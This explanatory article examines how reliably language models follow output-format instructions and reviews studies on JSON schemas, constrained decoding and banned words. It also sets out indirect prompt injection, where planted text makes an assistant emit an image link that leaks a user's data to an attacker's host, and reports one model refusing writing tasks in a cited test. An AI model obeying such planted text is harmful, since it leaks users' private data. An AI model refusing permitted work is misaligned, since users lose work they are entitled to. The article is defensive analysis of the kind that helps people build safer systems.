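# How reliably language models follow instructions about output format, and when output filters are enough

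## Why the form of a model's output matters

A large language model is a program that continues text. It receives a prompt, which may contain a developer's instructions, a user's question and documents the application has added, and produces a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sometimes only a person reads the reply, but often other software reads it first and acts on it. A browser turns markup into headings, links and pictures. An accounting program extracts an invoice total from JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. In an agent, which is a model connected to tools such as a mailbox, the model writes the name of a tool and its inputs, and ordinary code then runs the tool.

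A structured payload is a piece of model output that software interprets and acts on, such as an image link, HTML, JSON or a tool call. Developers try to govern these payloads with format instructions, which tell the model to use or avoid a given output form. An extra sentence before the JSON can crash the program that reads it, and an unwanted image link can make a browser contact a server unknown to the developer. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, a guide from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security flaws, lists more serious cases, in which an application passes model text straight to a system shell, a database or a file path. OWASP recommends treating the model like any other user, which in web security means checking everything it sends. Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, and so gains indirect access to whatever the output controls.

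### From a sentence to a network request

Suppose a user asks a travel site's assistant for this week's weather in Lisbon. The developer has instructed the model to include a chart from a weather service, and the model writes a line of Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. The line contains a caption and the chart's address, which includes the name of the weather service's host (the computer that serves the chart) and ends with `city=Lisbon`.

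At this point the model has produced only text. The assistant's renderer, the software that turns that text into what the user sees, recognises the notation and converts it into an HTML image tag. The browser reads the tag, connects to the host and requests the full address, including `city=Lisbon`. The host draws a chart for Lisbon and sends it back, and the user sees it without clicking anything. The host probably also logs the requested address, since websites commonly do so, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a 2023 post on a security researcher's blog, documents the same path from Markdown to image tag to automatic connection in Microsoft's assistant.

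The Lisbon case was harmless because the host needed the name of the city. But every step would have worked the same way with a different host in the address and something more private after the equals sign. The model needs no network access for this because the browser supplies it.

Whether a string counts as a structured payload depends on the program that displays it. A terminal window that prints plain text will show a web address and load nothing. Chat services such as Slack and Discord fetch any pasted link to show a title and a preview picture, so a bare address is enough to cause a request, as the software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted. An application that posts to Slack can switch off previews for its own messages. Microsoft (2025), in an account of how it defends its own products, also describes leaks through clickable links, which expose data only if the user clicks, and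 through tool calls, which let an agent send data out directly.

### Asking for a form, forbidding it, and hostile text

Instruction following for output format covers at least three questions, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

A developer who prompts a model for JSON wants valid JSON every time, and nobody in the exchange is trying to prevent that. Besides prompting, she can enforce the grammar with constrained decoding, in which the generating software blocks any token that would break the grammar.

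Another question is whether an instruction can stop a model from producing a format. Still, no one is trying to make the model break the instruction, but the developer now needs it to leave the format out of every reply, including replies to users who would like a picture.

Can hostile text override an instruction about output format? An attacker writes such text to make the instruction fail, and may revise it after each attempt.

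Good results on one question transfer poorly to the others. A model that can write a correct image link for the travel site can also write one for an attacker, and a thousand ordinary conversations without an image are weak evidence about what the model will do when a web page contains an instruction to include one. How often models follow the right instruction also depends on where the conflicting text comes from. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) found in *IH-Benchmark* that models followed the higher-ranking instruction in 84.6% of cases when a user contradicted the developer and in 69.6% when a tool's output contradicted the user. These averages cover many kinds of instruction, not just those about format.

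Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the prompt. In indirect injection, the text arrives inside a document, web page or tool result, and the user, who may be the victim, didn't write it and may never see it. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) described indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, demonstrated it against real products, and argued that applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also uses the term "agent hijacking".

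The blurring occurs because a language model, unlike a database, does not keep instructions separate from data. A database can process a query that contains a customer's name without ever executing the name as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model treats everything in the prompt as a sequence of tokens from which it predicts the next one. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this vulnerability. OpenAI is somewhat more hopeful about the models themselves. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that smarter models have become less vulnerable to crude planted commands, and that attackers have responded with text closer to the social engineering that fools people. Despite this difference, both sources recommend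 limiting what a successful attack can do.

### Where the control can sit

The developer of the travel assistant might want charts from the weather service and no other images. She can enforce this in the model, in an output filter, or in the design of the system around both.

A developer who writes a rule about output into her instructions relies on the model to obey it. The model's maker also trains it to give less weight to text planted by attackers. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the trained agent refuses, but it gives no figure. Microsoft calls such measures probabilistic because they make an attack less likely to work without ruling it out.

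An output filter is code or a classifier outside the model that checks, changes or blocks the output before it takes effect. A simple filter could delete every image link that doesn't point to the weather service. OpenAI uses a subtler rule for addresses that its agents fetch automatically. A separate crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, records addresses on the public web. The agent may load an address if that exact address is in the record, because one newly built from a user's private data is unlikely to be there. Otherwise, the system tells the agent to try another website or warns the user before loading the address.

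Some security writers distrust filters of every kind. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, notes that some products claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. David C warns against lists of known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword a request endlessly. This warning applies most to filters on incoming text. A filter on outgoing text has far fewer variations to catch, because a particular renderer loads only images written in certain ways. A developer who knows the renderer might be able to cover them all, provided the filter recognizes every image link that the renderer does.

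System design removes either the capability an attacker would use or the secret they want. A renderer that never loads images gives the attacker no image request to exploit. A destination allow-list is a milder measure that lets output load from or send to named hosts only, whatever the content. Microsoft's fix for Bing Chat appears to have included one, enforced by the browser and limited to a few of Microsoft's own hosts, as far as Embrace The Red could tell from outside. OpenAI objects that a list of trusted sites is not a complete solution, because a trusted site may forward a request elsewhere and because frequent warnings teach people to click through them. That objection is strongest for an agent that browses the whole web, and weaker for the travel assistant, which needs only one host.

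Withholding private data from a model prevents it from leaking that data, even when nothing blocks outgoing requests. Willison's rule is to avoid giving one agent private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate outward all at once. David C recommends a related principle, that a model reading text from some party should hold only that party's privileges. Both rules make assistants less useful. An assistant that summarises a user's email must read private messages, some of which strangers wrote. In such cases Microsoft sometimes relies on the user's consent. Its Outlook assistant drafts a message, and the user has to press send.

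### Ten trials and the rates they give

Measurements of these controls use several rates that readers easily confuse. For example, a test might run ten trials of an assistant whose developer has told it to answer in plain text, without markup. In each trial, the assistant summarises a document in which an attacker has planted an instruction to include an image link. The attacker wants to learn the user's city. An output filter processes the model's response before the renderer receives it.

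| Trials | Model's output | Filter | What the attacker's host receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Plain text | Passes it | Nothing |
| 6 | Text with bold headings, no image | Passes it | Nothing |
| 7 | Image link containing the city | Removes the link | Nothing |
| 8 | Image link with the city left blank | Passes it | A request without the city |
| 9 and 10 | Image link containing the city | Passes it | The city |

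The compliance rate is the share of trials in which the model follows the instruction that has priority. Here that is the developer's instruction, which the model followed in trials 1 to 5, so the compliance rate is 50%. The emission rate is the share of attack trials in which the model outputs the forbidden payload, before any filter acts. If we count the image link as the payload, the emission rate is 40%. The two rates do not add up to 100% because in trial 6 the model broke the rule without producing an image.

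The miss rate is the share of emitted payloads that the output filter lets through. The model emitted four links across the ten trials, and the filter passed three of those four, so the miss rate is 75%. The attack success rate is the share of attack trials that reach the attacker's stated goal. Only trials 9 and 10 did, so it is 20%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 20% figure for a product whose filter let most of the links through.

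A fifth figure, the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless outputs that the filter blocks. The filter blocked none of the six replies without an image, but six replies to an attacker's documents are a poor test of this rate. A developer would measure it on ordinary traffic, including any requests where users have good reason to want an image.

Published numbers need the same care. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a test of planted text in industrial paperwork such as customs classification, reports that 1,953 of 3,000 attacks succeeded (65.1%). It rightly excludes 150 runs that contained no attack; including them would lower the rate to 62%. The total also combines attacks with different goals. Attempts to falsify a document's content succeeded in 74% to 97% of trials, depending on the task, while attempts to extract data succeeded in 61% to 71%.

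The gap between emission and success can be much wider than in the ten imagined trials. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) analysed entries to a public contest in which people attacked an email assistant. In the first phase, 11.11% of the 370,724 entries led to a tool call, the closest equivalent to an emission, and 0.814% achieved the whole goal, or about one call in fourteen. Calls with the wrong content or recipient account for only a small part of the difference. By subtraction, most of the unsuccessful calls seem to have come from entries that one of the assistant's defences had flagged. The entries include contestants' failed experiments, so neither percentage is the chance that a finished attack works.

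### Why one run settles little

A test of a conventional parser can give a yes-or-no answer because the same input gives the same result, but a language model's reply depends partly on chance. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the surrounding software picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. If the token that opens an image link has a 2% chance at some point in the reply, about two in a hundred runs from that point will produce it, and the rest of the reply will depend on it.

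Developers can set the "temperature" to zero so that the software always takes the most probable token, but the same prompt can still produce different outputs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation mainly to the load on the server. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a different total. In a small demonstration, adding eight numbers in shuffled orders gave 102 different totals, though their true sum is zero. Such small differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the software chooses.

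In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT that, according to OpenAI, worked in 50% of tests with the same user request. A tester who tried it only once could have concluded either that it was harmless or that it was severe.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined refusals of harmful requests and found that judging each prompt by a single run misclassified 7.6% of prompts. It recommends at least three runs per prompt. Three runs may be enough to show what a model usually does, but they are far too few to detect rare failures. If a model emits a forbidden link in 2% of runs, there is about a 94% chance that three runs will all be free of it. A tester needs about 150 runs of the same prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing that failure at least once.

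## Asking for JSON and nothing else

A developer who wants to feed a model's reply straight into a program usually asks for JSON and supplies a schema. The schema lists the fields the program expects, the type of each (text, number, true or false), and any limits, such as a maximum length or a set of permitted values. No attacker is involved, so any failures come from the model, the schema or the software around them. The failure rate here is a minimum for the harder cases, where a user or an attacker tries to make the model break the format.

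### Nine models and a strict schema

In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026. Each run used a question from either a general-knowledge set or a set about company finances. The model first listed the entities in the question, such as people and places, and gave each an identifier. It then wrote down facts about them, and finally answered the question with a confidence score. At each of the three steps, the prompt contained the schema and told the model to return only JSON, with no prose or Markdown code fence.

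A code fence is a pair of lines, each starting with three backticks, that makes a Markdown renderer show the text between them as code. This looks tidy in a chat window, but a JSON parser rejects a fenced reply at the first backtick.

Verma's program checked each reply exactly as it arrived, using Pydantic, a Python library that validates data. If the check failed, the program sent the error message back to the model and asked again, up to three more times. Including retries, the models made 3,997 attempts, of which 1,126 (28.2%) failed. Almost no model in the study failed at close to that average rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the failures, and without it the rate is 9.3%.

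| Model | Attempts | Failed | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,329 | 66.1% | Code fence |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 313 | 21.4% | Code fence |
| GPT-4o | 250 | 16.0% | Returned the schema instead of filling it in |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 178 | 15.7% | Text too long |
| GPT-4o mini | 242 | 13.6% | Identifier broke the required pattern |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 266 | 5.3% | Identifier broke the required pattern |
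| Claude Opus 4.8 | 265 | 4.9% | Text too long |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 266 | 4.1% | Identifier broke the required pattern |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 255 | 3.5% | Identifier broke the required pattern |

The table covers the main version of the schema. The totals above also include 633 attempts on two looser versions.

About two in five of these failures were still pure JSON, such as a reply with an over-long sentence in one field. The rest broke the instruction to send JSON and nothing else by adding a fence or introductory prose. In Verma's counts, Haiku 4.5 put a fence around 640 of its 1,329 replies. The other eight models together added a fence or an introduction in 50 of 2,668 attempts, or 1.9%. Sonnet 5 wrote 41 of those 50 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote the other nine.

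All 475 of Haiku's first replies had a fence, although the prompt explicitly forbade one. After the error message, 165 of the 475 second replies still had one, but no later reply did. Newer models don't always follow this instruction more reliably. Sonnet 4.6 wrote no fence in 502 attempts, while the newer Sonnet 5 wrote one in about one attempt in eight.

For other models, an explicit ban on fences does seem to be enough. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, gave GPT-4o and Google's small Gemma 2 model 1,319 school arithmetic problems, with a plain request for a JSON object and no mention of fences. Both models fenced every reply, so none of the JSON was usable, even though 95.7% of GPT-4o's answers and 88.4% of Gemma's were correct. The team's automatic prompt-writing tool then added a line forbidding fences, among other changes, and GPT-4o's share of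 correct answers in usable JSON rose to 95.2%. This is consistent with Verma's study, which used a different task, where the prompt banned fences from the start and GPT-4o wrote none.

### What lay under the fences

Many developers delete code fences with a line or two of code. Verma did this to all 681 fenced replies, and only 327 (48.0%) then passed. Nearly all the others had a text field over its length limit. Of Sonnet 5's 41 fenced replies, 37 passed after the fence was removed, compared with only 290 of Haiku's 640.

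The fence also wasted Haiku's retries. The parser failed on the first character and reported bad JSON before the length check could run, so the error message did not mention the over-long field. In all 24 cases where Haiku used up its four attempts at a step, the field that was too long on the last attempt had been too long since the first. Verma suggests removing the fence before composing the error message, but did not test this.

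Retries did allow most runs to finish. Seven of the nine models completed every run, and GPT-4o mini completed 69 of 70. Haiku completed 142 of 166, averaging 9.36 attempts per completed run. Three attempts would have been enough if every reply had passed.

Many failures are due more to the schema than to the model. Sonnet 4.6 wrote answers of 417 to 500 characters against a limit of 400, and notes of up to 315 characters against a limit of 250. When Verma checked the same 178 replies against a version of the schema with higher limits, failures dropped from 28 to 10. A GPT-5.6 model, asked for an identifier for a street address, gave `888_7th_avenue`. The prompt required identifiers to begin with a letter but included no instructions for turning a house number into a valid name.

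More strangely, GPT-4o returned the schema itself instead of an answer that followed it in 29 of 70 first attempts at the final step.

These percentages describe one pipeline and may not apply to others. A single author wrote the schemas, ran the tests and checked the failure labels by hand. In a blind check of 100 labels, 69 matched the software's, though most of the disagreements concerned lengths that nobody can judge by eye. The attempts are also not independent, because each failure triggers a retry. A model that fails often therefore contributes more attempts, and each retry starts from a conversation that already contains a failure. Counting only first attempts avoids that problem, and 2,192 of 2,896 (75.7%) passed, though Haiku's 475 failures again lower the figure. The models also ran under different sampling settings, because five of them do not let the developer set the temperature.

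In real use, failures were rarer on average but common with deeply nested schemas. ScrapeGraphAI is a software library that uses a language model to extract data from web pages. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 9 million extractions that the library's users ran in 2025, and in 93% of them the reply fitted the user's schema. Two schemas for Chinese shopping sites made up nearly 5 million of these extractions, so the paper also reports on a balanced set with at most five examples of each schema. In that set, 96.5% of replies fitted. When a schema placed fields seven or more levels deep, the share of valid replies fell from 98% to 20%. GPT-4o mini wrote 87.4% of the replies in the balanced set, so the exact thresholds may not hold for newer models.

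### Valid JSON with the wrong values

Verma checked only whether a reply fitted the schema. An invoice program also needs the right total.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models' replies fit a schema and how often the values in them were correct. It gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the reply with a verified answer. The texts were Wikipedia passages, text extracted from scanned documents, and meeting transcripts. The share of replies that parsed and fitted the schema ranged from 84.5% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to 99.3% for GPT-5.4. The highest share of correct values was 80.4%, from GLM-4.7, an open model. A later edition, Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard*, ranks 29 models, including one of Interfaze's own, and puts Gemini 3.1 Pro first on values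 at 82.0%.

Part of the gap comes from strict scoring. A model gets no credit for a value if it writes "United States" where the answer key has "American", or lists the right items in a different order. A reply that breaks the schema scores zero on every value it contains. But some of the errors would cause problems in any application. In one meeting, the participants set a target market of "15 to 35 years", and a model returned "25 to 35", which any parser would accept.

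The gap between schema-valid JSON and correct values was wider for long texts. On the meeting transcripts, which average about 7,300 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate of correct values, at 23.7%, while it produced schema-valid JSON 86.0% of the time.

### How constrained decoding works

A developer need not rely on the model to follow the schema, because the generating software can enforce it through constrained decoding. Suppose the travel assistant only has to report whether it will rain. Its grammar might have two rules:

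```
reply  →  {"rain": value }
value  →  true  or  false
```

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token, as usual. The software then sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and divides each remaining probability by the sum of those that remain, so that they add up to one again. If A is the set of tokens the grammar allows at that point, an allowed token t gets

p′(t) = p(t) ÷ (sum of p over all tokens in A).

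The table follows one reply with invented probabilities, and for simplicity treats `{"rain":` as a single token.

| Text so far | Probabilities from the model | Tokens the grammar allows | Probabilities after the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Code fence 60%, "Sure" 30%, `{"rain":` 10% | `{"rain":` | `{"rain":` 100% |
| `{"rain":` | `true` 50%, "maybe" 30%, `false` 20% | `true`, `false` | `true` 71%, `false` 29% |
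| `{"rain":true` | `}` 90%, a comma 10% | `}` | `}` 100% |
| `{"rain":true}` | End of reply 80%, more text 20% | End of reply | End of reply 100% |

The model was most likely to open with a code fence, but the mask prevented it. An instruction in the prompt can only shift the probabilities in the second column. The mask blocks every token the grammar doesn't allow, whatever its probability, so no text in the prompt, even hostile text, can make the reply break the grammar.

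Real tokens don't match the parts of a grammar so neatly, and a vocabulary is too large to check from scratch at every step, so the software does much of the work in advance. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) compares two common tools. Outlines turns the schema into a finite-state machine, which maps each position the output can reach to the tokens allowed there. XGrammar compiles a grammar and marks which tokens are allowed with a row of ones and zeros.

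The table also shows a limit of the method. If the forecast is uncertain, "maybe" might be the most accurate answer, but the grammar doesn't allow it, so its 30% probability goes to `true` and `false`. The mask doesn't help if the reply hits a length limit after `{"rain":`. Every token so far is legal, but the JSON is incomplete. JSON Schema can't express some rules, such as the requirement in Verma's pipeline that a field called `entity_count` match the number of entities in a list. A program has to check that afterwards.

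### What enforcement achieved

Chavan tested the method on five small open models, with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using 14 tasks such as reading a receipt or writing a function call. Without constraints, between 78.6% and 100% of each model's replies fitted the schema. With either tool, all replies did. The sample was only 70 replies per tool, but the result is what one would expect from a mask that covers the whole schema.

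The mask also eliminated some wrong values. Two models had been writing the receipt's prices as text, `"4.98"` in quotation marks, where the schema required a number. The mask prevented this, and the numbers they wrote were correct. But it could not add a missing step. One task called for a web search followed by an email, and the smallest model produced only the search under every condition. The schema accepted a list with one call. Another model, under XGrammar, made both calls and received full marks, though the body of its email consisted of the numbers one to five with nothing after them.

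Studies disagree on how much the mask slows generation. Chavan measured a slowdown of less than 4% for XGrammar on four models, and 9% to 13% for Outlines. Galeone and colleagues found that replies under a JSON grammar took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as replies to a bare question, and that accuracy could suffer. The Qwen 2.5 model they tested gave a correct answer in valid JSON for 74.3% of problems when the prompt asked for JSON, 46.9% when a prompt and a grammar worked together, and 32.8% with the grammar alone. But these constrained runs left out the written format instructions, so the mask was forcing the model into a format it had not been told to use, which may account for some of the loss. The team also promotes its own prompt-writing tool as the alternative, and a slow grammar makes that tool look better. A developer would do well to keep the schema in the prompt even when software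 enforces it.

Developers who use a commercial model normally depend on the vendor to apply the constraint. OpenAI promises in its *Structured Outputs* guide that the model will always follow the supplied schema. Singh and colleagues tested this kind of service on their 115 meeting transcripts, putting the schema in the prompt and also passing it to the vendor to enforce. The share of schema-valid replies rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77.3% to 86.9% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. No model reached 100%, and the share of correct values hardly changed.

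Singh and colleagues do not explain the fall. OpenAI's guide lists three exceptions to its promise. The model may refuse a request on safety grounds, the reply may hit the token limit and stop unfinished, and the service does not support every feature of JSON Schema.

Refusals seem unlikely for transcripts of ordinary meetings. The token limit is more plausible, because the benchmark cut off every reply at 2,048 tokens and its meeting schemas call for long nested lists. But the limit also applied to the runs without enforcement, so it could explain the fall only if enforcement made GPT-5.4's replies longer. An unsupported schema feature seems the most likely of the three because it would affect only the enforced runs, though nothing published in the benchmark confirms it. Chance may also have played a part, since the fall amounts to about seven transcripts and the same prompt can give different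 replies even at temperature zero.

Unsupported schema features are a known weakness of constrained decoding in general. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested six constrained-decoding systems on about 10,000 schemas from real software. According to Verma's summary, the systems differed substantially in which schema features they supported. A developer who relies on a length limit or a pattern should therefore test whether her vendor enforces it, and should still validate the output.

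### A valid reply can still hold a link

Even perfect enforcement would leave the travel assistant exposed. Suppose its schema has three fields: the city as text, the day's high as a number, and a summary of at most 200 characters. A planted instruction in a web page has worked, and the model returns this, where `IMAGE-LINK` stands for a Markdown image link to a host the developer has never heard of, with part of the user's conversation in the address:

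```json
{"city": "Lisbon", "high_c": 24, "summary": "Sunny, light wind. IMAGE-LINK"}
```

The reply parses, all three fields are present with the right types, and the summary is short enough. Constrained decoding would have allowed every token, including the link, because the schema permits any characters in a text field. Every reply could therefore match the schema and still contain such a link. If the application then renders the summary as Markdown, the data reaches the unknown host.

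Free-text fields like this one are common. Verma's schema allowed 400 characters for each fact. A sample schema in Singh and colleagues' benchmark has an unrestricted text field for the model's reasoning. In OpenAI's guide, an example schema for generating parts of a web page limits the elements to six types, such as buttons and forms, but lets the model write any name and value for their attributes, which commonly hold web addresses. Tool calls have the same gap, since a call that emails a stranger can match the schema for sending email as exactly as one that emails a colleague.

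A schema does protect the fields it restricts tightly, because a number or a choice between `true` and `false` cannot contain a link. The developer can therefore avoid letting the model write addresses at all. She could add a field called `chart` that accepts only `none`, `rain` or `temperature`, and have her own code build the address of the matching picture at the weather service. Planted text might then cause the user to see the wrong chart, but it could not choose the host or add anything to the address.

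The summary still has to be free text, so its protection must come from an output filter or from the renderer.

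## Telling a model not to use a form

The easiest way to protect a free-text field is to add a sentence to the prompt. The travel site's developer could tell the model never to put an image or a link in the summary. Even if there is still no attacker and no user who wants a picture, she can't assume that the model will comply. In Verma's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 put a code fence around every first reply although the prompt forbade it.

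Four studies from 2026 measured how often models obey prohibitions like this, but none banned image links. Only one banned markup, and it reports compliance for two small models. Another, which banned words, letters and digits, is the only one to report compliance for frontier models (the most capable available when it ran).

### Bans on lists and punctuation

In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) took 40 questions, such as how vaccines work or how to prepare for a job interview, and added an instruction to each not to use certain characters or words. They drew three replies per question, so each percentage below is based on 120 replies. They used software to check whether the replies followed the instruction.

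| Forbidden | Llama 3.1 8B complied | Qwen 2.5 7B complied |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet points, numbered lists, dashes used as lists | 100% | 100% |
| Commas | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Semicolons | 100% | 83.3% |
| Colons | 65.8% | 96.7% |
| The word "the" | 92.5% | 99.2% |
| Five linking words, such as "however" | 98.3% | 91.7% |
| Commas and colons | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| Commas and lists | 95.8% | 100% |

Llama used a colon in about a third of the replies where the prompt forbade it. The team attributes this to the model's habit of writing headings such as "Step 1:". The model learned this habit during instruction tuning, the training on sample requests and good replies that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The ban mentions only the colon, which is one part of the model's habitual way of laying out an answer.

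Habit alone can't explain the results in the table, because unconstrained answers often used numbered steps too, and both models avoided them every time lists were banned. The difference may come from the wording, since the ban on lists ended by telling the model to write only in flowing prose paragraphs, while the ban on colons didn't say what to write instead.

The combined ban on commas and colons supports the same conclusion. Llama obeyed both bans in 98.3% of replies. If the bans worked independently, it would have obeyed both in only 99.2% × 65.8% = 65.3%. When commas were banned, the model tended to replace its usual layout with a short passage of plain sentences, which had no headings to put colons in. So prescribing a different layout may work better than forbidding one mark that belongs to the old one, though the experiment didn't test this directly.

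Even a perfect score on 120 replies doesn't rule out a failure rate of one or two in a hundred, especially since each question appears three times.

Obeying the bans also made the answers worse. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had another model compare each reply with an unconstrained answer to the same question and rate how thoroughly each covered the topic. The ban on lists lowered the rating by 13% for Llama and 12% for Qwen, while the ban on commas lowered it by 27% and 61%, respectively. Ten human raters, who didn't know which reply was which, found losses of a similar size overall. Under a different judge, the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost more on average than the 8-billion one (35% against 26%).

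Even a ban on opening pleasantries such as "Certainly!" cut Qwen's average reply from 448 words to 113. Many developers include this kind of instruction to get clean output.

Replies regained most of the lost length when the model first answered freely and then rewrote its answer under the ban. On ten of the questions, Llama's replies kept 96% of their original length this way, compared with 49% when the ban was in the first prompt. Qwen's kept 59%, compared with 13%. A developer who wants plain text could use the same two steps, or let the model write Markdown and remove it with ordinary code.

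### When the prompt names the forbidden word

Llama's results with colons suggest that a ban is harder to keep when the model would probably have produced the forbidden thing anyway. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) measured this for words. Rana used 2,500 prompts, each asking Qwen 2.5 7B for a one-word answer but forbidding the natural one. For example, a prompt might ask for the capital of France without the word "Paris". The model answered each prompt 16 times, for a total of 40,000 replies. The figures here come from a revised version of the paper, for which Rana corrected errors in the first version and reran every experiment.

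Rana's "semantic pressure", written P₀, is the probability that the model answers with the word when nothing forbids it. Where P₀ was below 0.2, the model broke the ban in 5% of replies, and where it was 0.8 or more, in 44%. A fitted curve gives the average share of replies that break the ban:

share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

The curve predicts a failure rate of 5% for a word the model would never have used and 45% for one it was certain to use. Individual prompts scatter widely around the curve, so it predicts the failure rate of a large set of prompts better than that of a single prompt.

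The ban itself seems to cause some of these failures, because a prompt has to mention a word to forbid it, and mentioning a word can make it more likely. Rana compared the word's probability with and without the ban, and counted a failure when the model's most probable answer broke the ban. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the 624 prompts where the model failed and in 13% of the 1,876 where it complied. This means the model failed on roughly 41% of the about 410 prompts where the ban raised the probability, compared with 22% of the rest.

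The clearest cases are those where the model was unlikely to use the word without the ban (P₀ below 0.2). In 62 of these 1,004 prompts, the model answered with the word once it was forbidden. The average rise in the word's probability in those 62 cases (0.41) proves little, because nearly all of them required a rise for an improbable word to become the top choice. But the prompts with and without the ban were otherwise identical, and without it the model would probably have given a different answer.

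In most failures, however, the ban lowers the word's probability, but not by enough. At high pressure, the average reduction was 0.90 when the model complied and only 0.19 when it failed. The model calculates each token in 28 successive stages, called layers, and Rana traced the difference to the last six. In those layers, one type of component raises the forbidden word's probability and another lowers it. Replacing the internal values in the late layers with values from a run without the ban changed the word's probability, whereas the same replacement in the first 18 layers had almost no effect.

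Giving more weight to the forbidden word than to "Do not" also does not explain the failures. The model did this in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

To keep the forbidden word out of the prompt, Rana suggests forbidding a category ("do not mention any cities") or describing what is wanted, but did not test either. The equivalent for markup would be to ask for plain sentences without showing what an image link looks like, which is easy to try. The 44% figure should not be applied to markup, because the forbidden word was the right answer in these prompts, whereas a weather summary never needs a picture.

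### Reasoning before the answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before their final reply, which gives them a chance to detect a forbidden word before the user sees it. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani et al., 2026) tested this with Taboo, a party game in which a player describes a word without using the other words on the card. The test used 194 Italian cards and also forbade words with the same root as a listed one. OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B wrote one description per card in each setting.

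When the prompt banned certain words, 97.4% of descriptions avoided them with reasoning and 72.2% without it. The ban clearly had an effect in both settings, since only 34.0% and 24.7% avoided the words when the prompt didn't mention them.

Reasoning may not account for the whole 25-point difference. The two settings also had different length limits, and only the runs with reasoning used a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. Some software counts tokens in the prompt as having appeared. If that happened here, the penalty made every word on the forbidden list less likely, much as a weak filter would. Google's Gemma 3, with only 4 billion parameters, complied on 91.2% of cards, so a small model can follow this kind of ban fairly well without reasoning.

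People made similar mistakes. Under the same strict rule about shared roots, 82.1% of 39 descriptions that human players gave spontaneously were valid, compared with 97.5% of 40 that they had time to prepare.

The study also used constrained decoding to block the forbidden words during generation. That removed nearly all the violations, but GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning then gave away the answer itself on 17.5% of cards, up from 3.1%. Blocking the forbidden words had pushed the model toward saying the answer, which was neither forbidden in the prompt nor blocked.

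### Many instructions at once

A system prompt that forbids images usually sets other rules too, such as a length, language, tone or layout. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on short writing tasks with one to 12 instructions each. The instructions came from a pool of 36 types, such as writing an exact number of sentences, including a table or avoiding a given word. Code, rather than a model, checked whether each instruction was followed.

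Simple bans were among the easiest instructions to follow. When the ban was the only instruction, the 15 models on average avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time and digits 99% of the time. They still avoided the forbidden word 87% of the time in prompts with eight or more instructions. These rates are much higher than Rana's, partly because an essay on renewable energy seldom needs the one forbidden word. Banning a letter was far harder, with 47% compliance when it was the only instruction, because the model has to check every word it writes.

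The strongest models did much better on that letter ban. Across the whole test, GPT-5.5 failed it 58 times and Claude Opus 4.7 146 times, while the older Llama 3.1 405B failed it 511 times. In 50 of its 58 failures, GPT-5.5 refused the task and used the letter while explaining that it couldn't do it. In 46 of its failures, Claude used the letter while restating the rule. A ban on markup could fail the same way if a model showed the user the image link it was leaving out, because a renderer would load the link regardless of the surrounding text.

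As instructions accumulated, every model kept a smaller share of them, though Claude Opus 4.7 improved slightly at first.

| Model | 1 instruction | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | Fewer than half of replies keep every instruction from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 85.8% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 instructions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 78.0% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 instructions |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% | 73.3% | 65.0% | 50.2% | 23.5% | 3 instructions |
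| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2% | 51.0% | 44.8% | 41.2% | 36.3% | 2 instructions |

The percentages are the share of individual instructions that each model followed. They also depend on the test conditions. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 had a limit of 16,384 tokens per reply, four times that of the others, because it uses many tokens for reasoning. With the same limit as the others, it ranked tenth instead of second.

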